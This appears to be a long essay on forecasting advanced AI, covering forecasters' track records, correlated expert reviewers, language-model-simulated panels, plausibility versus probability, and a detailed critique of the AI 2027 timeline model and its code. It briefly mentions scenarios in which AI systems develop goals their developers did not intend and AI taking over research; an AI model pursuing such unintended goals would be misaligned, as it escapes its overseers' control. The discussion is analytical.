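| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

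The forecasters did very well on two benchmarks, overestimated one and underestimated two. On Cybench, some expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because these would suggest that their models were dangerous. The largest errors were outside the benchmarks. Many forecasters assumed that revenue would double or triple, as it had before, but it grew almost fivefold. They also expected the public to worry about technology far more than it did.

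Three further questions were about OpenAI's own ratings of its models' risks. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three rose. The average squared error was about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone by, but these ratings are closer to what governments worry about than benchmark scores are.

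Epoch AI also compared people who expected human-level machines by 2030 with people who expected them later, and the two groups did about equally well. This makes it hard to settle a dispute about the 2030s by scoring forecasts for next year. Someone who thinks benchmarks leave out most of what makes people useful at work can predict rapid progress on benchmarks and still expect human-level machines to take much longer.

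Todd's comparison covers a longer period, the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. The leaders' record deserves some weight, but they have a commercial reason to predict fast progress, and people who always predict fast progress will look skilled whenever progress is fast. A slower period would test whether they can predict slow progress as well as fast.

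### Twenty reviewers, fewer sources

The Centre for Future Generations invited experts from academia, civil society and government to review *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, and excluded anyone with a direct industry affiliation. This protected the review from commercial interests, but it also excluded the people who know most about unreleased models and whose public forecasts turned out to be the most accurate.

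The Centre for Future Generations describes the process as inspired by Delphi. Reviewers saw a first draft in September 2024, and the structured sessions followed in November. Reviewers could comment in writing, but they also debated the drafts in online discussions, so the process was not anonymous. The Centre asked specialists extra questions about their own fields, such as biological weapons or Chinese AI, so far fewer than 20 people may have checked any one technical claim. The Centre added an ending to Take-off after DeepSeek's release, too late for the structured sessions to review it.

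The Centre counts 20 experts in the group, but its published list has 18 names. Three of the 18 are senior fellows at the Centre. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland were writing *AI 2027* at the AI Futures Project, and two others had worked at Convergence Analysis, which runs a research programme on AI scenarios. The list also includes a researcher from Epoch AI.

These reviewers are sensible people to ask about an AI scenario, but they are not independent of its sources. The Centre took its compute figures partly from Epoch AI and *AI 2027*, and it lists Kokotajlo's 2021 story among its models. If Epoch AI had overestimated how fast power stations can expand, the error could have entered the scenario through the Centre's research and passed review because several reviewers relied on the same estimate. Their approval would show that the scenario matches what they already believed.

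A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each of n reviewers estimates the date of an event with a typical error of 10 years, and that ρ is the correlation between any two reviewers' errors. The typical error of their average is

10 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) years.

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the average of 20 reviewers is typically off by 2.2 years. If shared reading raises ρ to 0.3, the typical error is 5.8 years, about the same as for three independent reviewers. Adding a thousand reviewers with the same correlation would reduce it only to about 5.5 years. Nobody has measured ρ for the Centre's reviewers, so 0.3 is only an illustration. But the Centre would probably have gained more from a few well-informed sceptics, such as an economist who studies slow adoption or an engineer who builds data centres, than from another ten people who write AI scenarios.

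Shared evidence can also change a whole group's forecasts at once. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027. Kokotajlo, who had expected this soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They had all reacted to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. The new forecast may well be right, but since they relied on the same estimate, their agreement is one important piece of evidence rather than several.

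### Panels simulated by a language model

Human panels are slow and expensive, and organisers rarely record who disagreed. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Andrew Ross and Alan Ross propose replacing or supplementing them with panels simulated by a language model. They tested the idea on Germany's energy transition up to 2050.

A single model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, played all five experts, who covered policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the wider world. The simulated panel chose 15 factors, each with three possible states, and filled in a cross-impact matrix by scoring how each state influences every state of the other factors. This takes 15 × 14 × 9 = 1,890 judgements, which would exhaust most human panels. A computer simulation then produced 10,000 pathways. The model next played ten stakeholders, including industry, unions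 and environmental groups, who chose one pathway. Finally, it played three modellers, who turned that pathway into numbers such as carbon prices.

Ross and Ross published the transcripts, which exceed 250,000 words, so an outsider can look up why the panel chose a particular score. This is impossible for most human workshops. Anyone can also rerun the panel with different members.

The test showed that the procedure works from start to finish, but Ross and Ross did not compare the judgements with those of human experts or with known answers, so it did not establish that the judgements are good. The chosen pathway reaches net-zero emissions, but the simulated stakeholders had been instructed to prefer pathways that do. The model also rated its confidence in each cross-impact score, and those ratings determined how much the score varied between runs. The measured robustness of a pathway therefore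 depends partly on whether the model gives lower confidence ratings to scores that are more likely to be wrong.

The simulated experts argued with each other. Ross and Ross had instructed them to be critical and not to agree too quickly. The arguments may bring up considerations that a scenario team had missed, which is a good reason to run such a panel before a human one. But the arguments are not independent evidence. If the model is wrong about the cost of hydrogen, all five experts can share the error, whatever positions they take in the debate. If the correlation between their errors is 0.9, the five are worth about 1.1 independent experts.

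Ross and Ross suggest that a different model could play each expert. This would help if the models made different mistakes, but they have learned from much of the same text. Adding models can also make a group worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a forecasting contest in which the ten best AI forecasters combined came within 0.26 points per question of a team of professionals, a negligible gap. A team of all 274 AI forecasters was 12.08 points behind.

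Such contests give AI forecasters a record on questions with known answers, which Ross and Ross's panel lacks. Cooke's method could use similar questions to weight simulated experts, provided the answers became known only after the model was trained. Otherwise the model might reproduce them from its training data. Even then, the record would cover mostly short-term questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI now matches or beats the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but that researchers do not yet know how far this success extends to other kinds. One of his examples is the conditional forecast, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. An official who wants to know how a licensing law would affect an AI race is asking for a conditional forecast.

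## Plausibility and probability

The Centre for Future Generations asked the reviewers of *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* whether its scenarios were plausible, where the analysis had gaps and how well it portrayed the key actors. Reviewers can judge plausibility more easily than they can make a conditional forecast, but an official learns less from a plausibility judgment.

An event is possible if nothing known rules it out. It is plausible if a well-informed person can see how it could come about from present conditions. Its probability is a number that expresses how strongly to expect it. A story in which a particular person wins the lottery is plausible, since people do win lotteries, but its probability may be one in many millions.

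Probabilities also obey rules that plausibility judgements do not. If exactly one of several outcomes must occur, their probabilities add up to 100%, so anyone who raises one has to lower another. But five scenarios can all be highly plausible. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, finds support for judging scenarios by plausibility in the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who measured belief by how surprised a person would be if something happened. A person can be equally unsurprised by several rival outcomes, and can add another without revising their judgements of the rest.

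Scenario planners often say that plausibility suits unprecedented events better than probability does. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire (2025) disagrees, because people also base judgements of plausibility on past outcomes and known possibilities. Someone may find it implausible that AI could take over AI research simply because nothing like it has happened.

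### What each detail costs

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Most readers would accept each step as they came to it, and could finish believing the whole story despite an almost 90% chance that at least one step is wrong.

| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
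|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

A scenario's ending can be likely even if the scenario itself is not. If four steps, each 80% likely, lead to superintelligence, the chance of the full sequence is 41%. If there is also a 30% chance of reaching superintelligence by another route when the sequence breaks down, the total is 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.3, or about 59%. A critic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps in *AI 2027* and concludes that superintelligence is improbable has left out the other routes.

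### Why detail persuades

Two events together cannot be more probable than either one alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed that people regularly break this rule, an error they called the conjunction fallacy. Several of their experiments used scenarios.

In July 1982 they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations. Tversky and Kahneman asked similar pairs of questions about oil consumption and, in a separate study of 245 students, about a flood:

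| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Estimate for the outcome alone | Estimate for cause and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Russia invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The figures are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. The added cause should have lowered every estimate, but it raised all three. (The version without the earthquake also required the flood to be in North America.) The forecasters rated the more detailed story about diplomatic relations more than three times as probable as the simpler one.

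Tversky and Kahneman attribute this error to the causal link between the two events. People find it easier to judge the probability of an effect given its cause than the probability that both occur, and the first, higher probability influences their answer. In another experiment, 58% of students thought it more probable that a randomly chosen man had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. Only 29% made the equivalent error when the question combined one man's heart attack with a different man's age.

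A commenter on Overcoming Bias, a blog about human judgement, objected that the forecasters who read about Poland had information that the others lacked. If an invasion was a likely cause that the others had overlooked, a higher estimate could be rational. This is a fair point about the Istanbul result, where no forecaster judged both versions, and it means that the lower figure could have been the mistaken one. But the objection does not apply to experiments in which one person judged both. When 147 students estimated percentages for a health survey, 65% gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men of any age who had had one.

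Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* that the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued such errors disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman's own results partly support this. The error rate fell from 65% to 25% when they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, and to 11% when students first had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. Scenario writers rarely present their stories as frequencies, so their readers usually don't get this help.

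### Tetlock's scenario exercises

The Istanbul forecasters each read a sentence or two, but Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent about twenty years scoring political experts' forecasts, studied experts working through whole sets of scenarios. He had them imagine various ways Canada might break up and various futures for the Japanese economy, and compared the probabilities they gave before and after.

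According to Bryan Caplan's account on Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. The experts had raised their estimates for events that did not happen, so their accuracy fell.

A made-up example shows why inconsistent probabilities are hard to repair. Suppose an expert gives Canada a 70% chance of staying together and a 30% chance of breaking up. She then imagines four kinds of break-up and gives them 25%, 23%, 20% and 20%, or 88% in total, without changing the 70%. Her probabilities now add up to 158%. If an analyst scales them down to 100%, the chance of a break-up becomes 56%. The numbers are consistent again, but the exercise has nearly doubled the probability of a break-up without any new evidence.

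Tetlock distinguished *hedgehogs*, who see the world through one big theory, from *foxes*, who draw on many ideas and doubt their own. Foxes usually forecast better, but the exercises misled them more, particularly in their own fields. According to LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book, scenarios of change misled people more than scenarios in which things stayed the same, and more detail made the effect worse. When Tetlock pointed out the impossible totals, hedgehogs tended to return to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards the ones they had formed during the exercise.

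Reviewers of AI scenarios are often open-minded specialists who spend months on detailed stories of radical change, so they may be unusually exposed to this effect. But LeCompte says there is limited evidence that scenario exercises reduce accuracy, and a later result suggests they can improve it. In *Better forecasting*, Collins describes a forecasting tournament whose participants received less than an hour of training a year, either in probabilistic reasoning or in developing scenarios. Each kind improved accuracy by about 10%. The scenario training warned forecasters against overpredicting change and against giving rival outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Imagining scenarios may therefore do little harm to the accuracy of people who know about these errors and check their totals.

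### Whether to publish probabilities

Practitioners have disagreed about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios since companies first took up the method. In the 1970s, Ian Wilson's team at General Electric wrote four scenarios for the American consumer market and assigned them intuitive probabilities, while Pierre Wack's team at Shell wrote two for the oil market without probabilities (Millett, 2014, *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*).

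The best-known dispute concerned the forty emissions scenarios that the IPCC published in 2000 without probabilities. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected the following year that governments deciding how much to spend on cutting emissions need to know how likely severe warming is, as well as how bad it would be. If experts refuse to estimate the likelihood, he argued, readers will supply their own probabilities, and most readers know less than the experts.

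A numerical example illustrates the first part of Schneider's argument. Suppose a safeguard costs €1 billion and would prevent €20 billion of damage in one scenario but do nothing in the others. On average, it pays for itself if that scenario is more than 5% likely. An official who knows only that the scenario is plausible cannot tell whether to buy the safeguard.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the IPCC scenarios, replied that scientists can estimate probabilities for many physical quantities from repeated measurements, but emissions are different because they depend on the world's economic development, which happens only once and is shaped by what people choose to do. They thought a probability for an emissions scenario would be an invented number that looked like a scientific finding. It would also draw attention towards the scenarios that experts favoured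 and away from the uncertainty that the full set was meant to show.

Schneider accepted that the probabilities would be subjective, but thought open estimates from specialists were better than unstated guesses by everyone else. Defenders of scenarios without probabilities can answer that users should consider the whole set and look for policies that work across it, which is a substantial method. Researchers used IS92a, one of the IPCC's 1992 scenarios, as their baseline, which supports Schneider's fear that readers will choose an expected future themselves. But a published probability might have given them an even better excuse to ignore the other scenarios.

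The charge that subjective probabilities are invented is less damaging if they contain real information. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, warned that numerical probabilities risk conveying "a degree of precision that does not exist" (quoted in Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017). That 2017 study, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this concern on 888,328 geopolitical forecasts. Rounding the numbers to match the broad verbal categories that analysts often use consistently made the forecasts less accurate, so the precise numbers contained information that words such as "likely" would have lost.

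Most of those forecasts concerned events only months away. *Long range subjective probability* scores predictions over 5, 10 and 25 years, using questions that Tetlock asked in 1988 and 1997. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. To give forecasters a fair chance, the study asked about things that change slowly, have changed before and have known causes. Superintelligence meets none of these conditions, so although the result suggests that long-range probabilities are not always worthless, it doesn't show that anyone can produce good ones for an AI takeoff.

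*The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* finds fundamental weaknesses in every forecasting method it reviews, including expert judgement, Delphi and prediction markets. It also describes scenario planning as problematic for rare events, so leaving out probabilities does not avoid the problem. In Mechanical Dolphin's *The Only Winning Move* (2020), Peter Scoblic, who studies how organisations think about the future, says that forecasters can be arrogant about their models, but that some scenario planners act as though "the future is wide open and we can imagine anything" and nothing can be known about it.

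Grübler and Nakicenovic's point about human choices seems to me the strongest objection to assigning probabilities to AI governance scenarios. A minister who asks how probable an AI race is may help decide whether it happens. A single probability would then have to include a guess about the minister's own policy, so a separate estimate for each policy under consideration would be more useful.

### Likelihood in the AI scenarios

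The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to take each future seriously and think about the decisions that could lead to it, rather than ask which was most probable. This choice suits scenarios meant for testing policies, and it avoids implying that the team had measured how likely each one was.

The scenarios still reflect some judgements of likelihood, such as the Centre's decision to exclude a US-China race without automated research. The Centre did not publish a probability for such a race or say how low a probability had to be for a scenario to be excluded. Readers therefore know that the Centre considered the remaining scenarios likely enough to keep, but not whether it thought one was ten times as likely as another.

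*AI 2027* took a different risk by telling one detailed story and putting a year in the title. In an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. Adding detail makes a statement less likely to be true but gives readers something specific to dispute. The team tried to write what it thought most likely on the main points, such as the role of government and whether AI systems end up with goals their developers did not intend. It then had to fill in details it considered improbable. Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the specific goals the AI systems develop in the story.

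Always choosing the most likely next event would not have solved the problem. Lifland gave the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. In any given month it probably won't happen, so a writer who follows that rule will never include it. Yet the chance of it happening at least once in three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%. The story would be too uneventful, even though its author had made the best guess at every step. Lifland thought the team had probably included too few such surprises, although each one would have given critics an improbable detail to attack.

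The team considered the race ending more likely, but wrote a second ending partly because they worried that a single one would make them look more confident than they were. They also wanted to show what success might require, but found it hard to write a realistic story in which the world gained much more than a few months to make AI safe.

When the AI 2027 team began writing in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. By publication in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. The team kept 2027 partly because it was Kokotajlo's most likely single year and partly because, as Alexander admitted in *Introducing AI 2027*, "it would be annoying to change". Lifland also said that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. A numerical forecast is quick to revise, but a detailed scenario may keep an old date because changing it would mean rewriting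 everything around it.

Many readers took 2027 as a prediction. In January 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead objected to coverage in the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other outlets in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They said they had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027, and they added a paragraph to the foreword of *AI 2027* to make this clearer. They also accused several outlets of comparing the old forecast's most likely year with a median from the new one.

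An invented forecast shows how much that matters:

| Year AGI arrives | Probability | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
| 2028 | 15% | 43% |
| 2029 | 12% | 55% |
| 2030 or later, or never | 45% | 100% |

The most likely single year for AGI to arrive is 2027, but there is an 80% chance that it does not arrive that year. The median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. A journalist who compared these two years would report a two-year delay, even though the forecast had not changed.

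Kokotajlo's actual median forecast had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a smaller change than a comparison with 2027 suggests, and it has moved again since. Lifland and colleagues accepted some responsibility because they had not reported their old medians or their new most likely year very prominently.

The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which has almost the same headline as the *Guardian* article, shows how readers can miss the qualification. The article mentions that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team expected a later date, but it opens with an expert who has "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". A reader who stopped there would conclude that a prediction had failed. Readers supplied their own probability, much higher than any of the authors would have given, which is close to what Schneider feared.

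### Between one number and none

Scenario teams have several options between assigning a probability to a whole story and using no probabilities. *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021) contrasts planners who think the future is too open to judge anything beyond whether a scenario is plausible with forecasters who believe they can calculate odds. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021) proposes combining the two approaches, using scenarios to describe possible futures and forecasters to judge how likely they are.

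One option is to give probabilities to broad classes of scenario. Forecasters can estimate the chance that AI makes AI research at least three times faster by the end of 2030, and the estimate can later be checked against what happened. Nobody can say much about the chance that every event in Take-off will occur, except that it is surely tiny. The classes must not overlap and must cover every case. The Centre's five scenarios do not meet this condition, so probabilities for them would need an extra class for all other futures. The writers would also have to state clearly that a 30% chance for a class does not mean that the story inside it has a 30% chance.

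Giving each step a conditional probability preserves more of the scenario. Suppose a team gives a 30% chance that AI automates coding by a certain date, a 40% chance that superintelligence follows within a year if it does, and a 70% chance that the United States and China are then still racing. The sequence has a probability of 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.7, or about 8%. An economist who expects bottlenecks can replace the 40% with 10%, which gives about 2%, and everyone can see which step they disagree about. The team can also estimate the last step separately with and without a treaty, so it does not have to predict the policy it is trying to inform.

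Ranges are a more honest way to express judgements that nobody can make precisely, such as Lifland's 10% or 20% for the AI systems' goals. In the example of the €1 billion safeguard, any probability between 10% and 20% leads to the same decision, so the official doesn't need an exact figure. If the range were 2% to 20%, the official would know that the decision depends on where in the range the probability lies, and could look for better evidence or a cheaper safeguard. But ranges widen quickly over a long story. If each of ten steps has a probability between 70% and 90%, the probability of the whole story is between 3% and 35%.

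All of these estimates take time, so a team has to choose which ones to ask for. RAND's *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a method developed with the forecasting platform Metaculus, brings together subject experts, forecasters and the people who will use the results. It focuses on factors that are both important to the policy and highly uncertain, because forecasts of these are the most useful. One example is the question of how the AI landscape will change now that companies have released AI agents as desktop products.

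The wording of the questions matters too. Tversky and Kahneman's health survey suggests asking about each event before asking about the combination, and asking for counts instead of percentages. A scenario team could ask its reviewers to imagine 100 ways the next decade might go and say in how many of them AI automates its own research, in how many the United States and China are racing, and only then in how many both happen.

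## Testing the model behind a narrative: the AI 2027 timeline model

Reviewers can imagine a hundred futures at most, but a computer can simulate thousands and count how many contain a given event. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) did this for the arrival of a *superhuman coder*, a turning point that *AI 2027* places in March 2027. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading AI company can do, but 30 times faster. It must also use so little computing power that the company could run 30 copies per human research engineer on 5% of its total.

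The model's first method extends a trend that METR published shortly before *AI 2027* appeared. By then the team had formed its views and mostly finished the story, so the date cannot have come from this method. The method can still be used to test whether the date is reasonable, if the model is sound. Outsiders were able to check that because the code is public and only about 300 lines long.

### How the model works

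The first method starts from a time horizon of 15 minutes, the length of task that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed with 80% success. It assumes the horizon doubles every 4.5 months. This figure is a compromise between METR's doubling time of about 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and a faster one of about 3.5 months since 2024, which was based on few data points.

In the model, the superhuman coder arrives when the horizon reaches a chosen level. Counting 2,000 working hours as a year, Jurkovic set this level at 1.5 months of human work, and Lifland set it at 10 years to allow for the limitations of METR's tests. The model then adds a few months for the AI to become fast and cheap, and subtracts about one because companies have better AIs than they release. The forecast is the spread of arrival dates from many runs, each with inputs drawn at random from ranges the forecasters chose.

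Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, to a curve that grows faster than exponentially, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Let H₀ be the starting horizon, T₀ the length of the first doubling and a the fraction by which each doubling shortens. The first n doublings then take

t = T₀ + T₀(1 − a) + … + T₀(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹ = T₀ [1 − (1 − a)ⁿ] / a.

Solving for n gives the number of doublings completed by time t:

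n = ln(1 − at/T₀) / ln(1 − a).

The horizon is H₀ × 2ⁿ, so

H(t) = H₀ (1 − at/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a)).

With a = 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6. The bracket shrinks to zero at t = T₀/a, which is 45 months when T₀ is 4.5 months. Because the exponent is negative, the horizon becomes infinite at that point, whatever its starting value.

| Months from the start | Exponential growth | Each doubling 10% shorter |
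|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 working years |
| 42 | 161 hours | 6,800 working years |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

The two curves are hard to tell apart in the first year, but the choice of level matters much less on the faster one. Lifland's level is 80 times Jurkovic's, yet the faster curve takes 29 months to reach Jurkovic's level and only 8 more to reach Lifland's. The exponential curve takes 45 months to reach Jurkovic's level and another 28 to reach Lifland's.

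The model then speeds up every curve, including the one labelled exponential, because better AI helps with AI research. Algorithmic progress speeds up gradually until, when the superhuman coder arrives, it is 5.5 times faster in Jurkovic's median estimate and 8.5 times faster in Lifland's.

### The second method

Lifland gives more weight to the other method, called *benchmarks and gaps*. It estimates when AI will score 1.5 on RE-Bench, the METR benchmark of AI research tasks, which is roughly what the best human could achieve in eight hours per task. It then adds time for everything a superhuman coder needs that RE-Bench does not test. The table gives the forecasters' median estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace:

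| What the AI still has to manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a human about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The company's own specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and low cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

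The team asked FutureSearch, a forecasting company, for separate estimates. Its account, *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, endorses the method for using data and letting forecasters estimate each part separately. But FutureSearch's median was 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. Lifland and FutureSearch used the same range of dates for the RE-Bench score, so most of the difference between their medians probably comes from the months in the table.

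A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* argues that forecasts of this kind have a poor record because people discover new gaps once AI has crossed the ones they listed. The reply in the same piece is that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from what superhuman coding requires. The last row of the table is the model's allowance for unforeseen gaps, and the forecasters' estimates for it differ almost fivefold.

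### Changing one input at a time

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended much of the model but thought the substance of the critique was excellent. Most of titotal's checks would work on any model behind a scenario.

One of these is sensitivity analysis, which means changing an input to see how far the result moves. The April model varied most of its inputs between runs but held two fixed: the starting horizon of 15 minutes, and the 10% by which each doubling shortens. Nobody had measured that 10%. The formula shows how much depends on it:

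| Shortening of each doubling | Months to reach Lifland's level | Months until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73 | Never |
| 5% | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 28 | 30 |

The starting horizon, which METR did measure, has little effect on the arrival time on this curve. If it had been under 4 minutes instead of 15, the AI would reach Lifland's level less than two months later. When a Reddit user started the model at 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival time was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

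Zvi agreed that the model breaks at that point, but said the forecasters had chosen their probabilities for AI that could already do tasks lasting minutes. Anyone using the model for much weaker AI, he said, should delay the faster growth until the horizon reaches that length. This is a reasonable answer to the nanosecond case but not to the 4-minute case, where a guess about the shape of the curve still affects the result more than the measurement does.

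Lifland had already begun to let the 10% vary in a revision dated May 2025, and this moved his medians by only about a month. The dates could still be very sensitive to the 10%, because letting an input vary in both directions mainly widens their spread and can leave the median almost unchanged.

### Running the model backwards

A hindcast can test a model of the future against the past. Nothing was special about 2025, so the model's equation for AI's effect on research should also hold for earlier years. titotal ran it backwards from 2025 and found that it implied progress was already about 66% faster than in 2022. In the same document as the equation, Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster.

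The test needed no new data because it compared two things the forecasters had already written down. It also pointed to a mistake. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a note to their forecast about a bug in this equation. They had meant to interpolate only the extra speed above the unaided pace of research, but the code interpolated the whole multiplier. Suppose research now runs at 1.1 times its unaided pace and will run at 8.5 times with a superhuman coder. Interpolating the extra speed, from 0.1 to 7.5, gives a total multiplier of 1.87 at the halfway point, while the code gave 3.06.

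The bug made the median date about nine months earlier. It also explains the strange hindcast, because in the faulty version the multiplier keeps falling towards zero as the model runs back in time. It should never fall below 1, which is the speed of researchers without AI. In the corrected version it falls only to 1, so algorithmic progress in 2025 is at most 10% faster than in any earlier year, which is within Jurkovic's range.

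### Fitting other curves to the same points

Another test is to look for a different curve that fits the data equally well. METR's report had 11 data points, and titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters. One was the model's own faster-than-exponential formula, without the extra speed-up from AI research. The other also grew faster than exponentially, with an exponent quadratic in time. The difference in fit was negligible, but by 2030 the first curve gave an infinite time horizon and the second a time horizon of a few months.

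Neither curve was the one used in the actual forecast. When titotal used the forecasters' median values and added the research speed-up, the resulting curve matched the historical points less well than either of them. Six further curves, each with some argument for trusting or ignoring certain points, put the arrival of the superhuman coder anywhere from mid-2026 to never. As titotal stressed, the six are not equally likely, but with so few points, the fit gives little reason to choose one.

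Zvi objected that this argument treats steady exponential growth as the normal case, when the question is whether AI will push growth above it. A forecaster has to make a best guess about the shape of the growth curve even if the data cannot settle it.

More data can narrow the choice of growth curve. By May 2026, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Starting from 15 minutes in March 2025 and assuming no research speed-up, a 7-month doubling time would give 1 hour by May 2026, the model's exponential curve would give 2.2 hours, and its faster curve would give 2.9 hours. The 7-month doubling time looks wrong, but the measurements are too rough to distinguish between the other two, especially as METR had revised its set of tasks in the meantime.

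The recent speed-up may be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and companies can no longer expand it so quickly. If so, an accelerating curve fitted to the data since 2024 will predict far too much growth.

Analysts can also vary how they prepare the data. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* repeated its test with four versions of each data set, including one with only record-breaking models and one with only the main releases of three companies. Its main conclusions held in all four.

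### Comparing the documents with the code

titotal found the last two problems by reading the code alongside the documents. *AI 2027* included a graph of time horizons rising towards a superhuman coder in early 2027, and team members later posted versions of it with new AI models added, as weak evidence that events were following the forecast. The model had not produced the curve. The caption described each doubling as 15% easier, while the code used 10%. The first version also gave the latest AI a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two oldest AI models.

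Lifland then plotted real simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, and agreed that the published curve did not represent them. This matters more than most drawing errors because a reader who saw a new data point land on the published curve would count it as a success for the model, although it did not test the model.

The other problem was that the simulation did not use the document's RE-Bench forecast. The document fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores and concluded that AI would reach a score of 1.5 in 2026, but the simulation used date ranges that the forecasters had chosen themselves, from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and from August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. At first titotal accused the team of leaving these ranges out of the write-up, then found them in a table and apologised, but maintained that readers would assume the fitted curve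 had produced the dates.

The fitted curve was also partly a guess, because the forecasters had assumed a maximum score of about 2. When titotal let the data determine the maximum, the curve levelled off almost immediately, near the existing scores. The forecasters were right to reject that version, because the best score at the end of 2025 was 1.13, nearly double their starting score of about 0.6.

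### The reply

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 under a scheme that rewards people for finding errors. They apologised for the graph and agreed to explain the RE-Bench dates more clearly. They also thought it plausible that RE-Bench should not be in the model, since it was partly left over from a version that predated METR's report.

They also withdrew one of their arguments for faster-than-exponential growth, which was that companies now release models sooner after training them. If older models waited seven months for release and newer ones wait one, a graph of release dates makes progress look faster than it was, so the argument supported slower growth.

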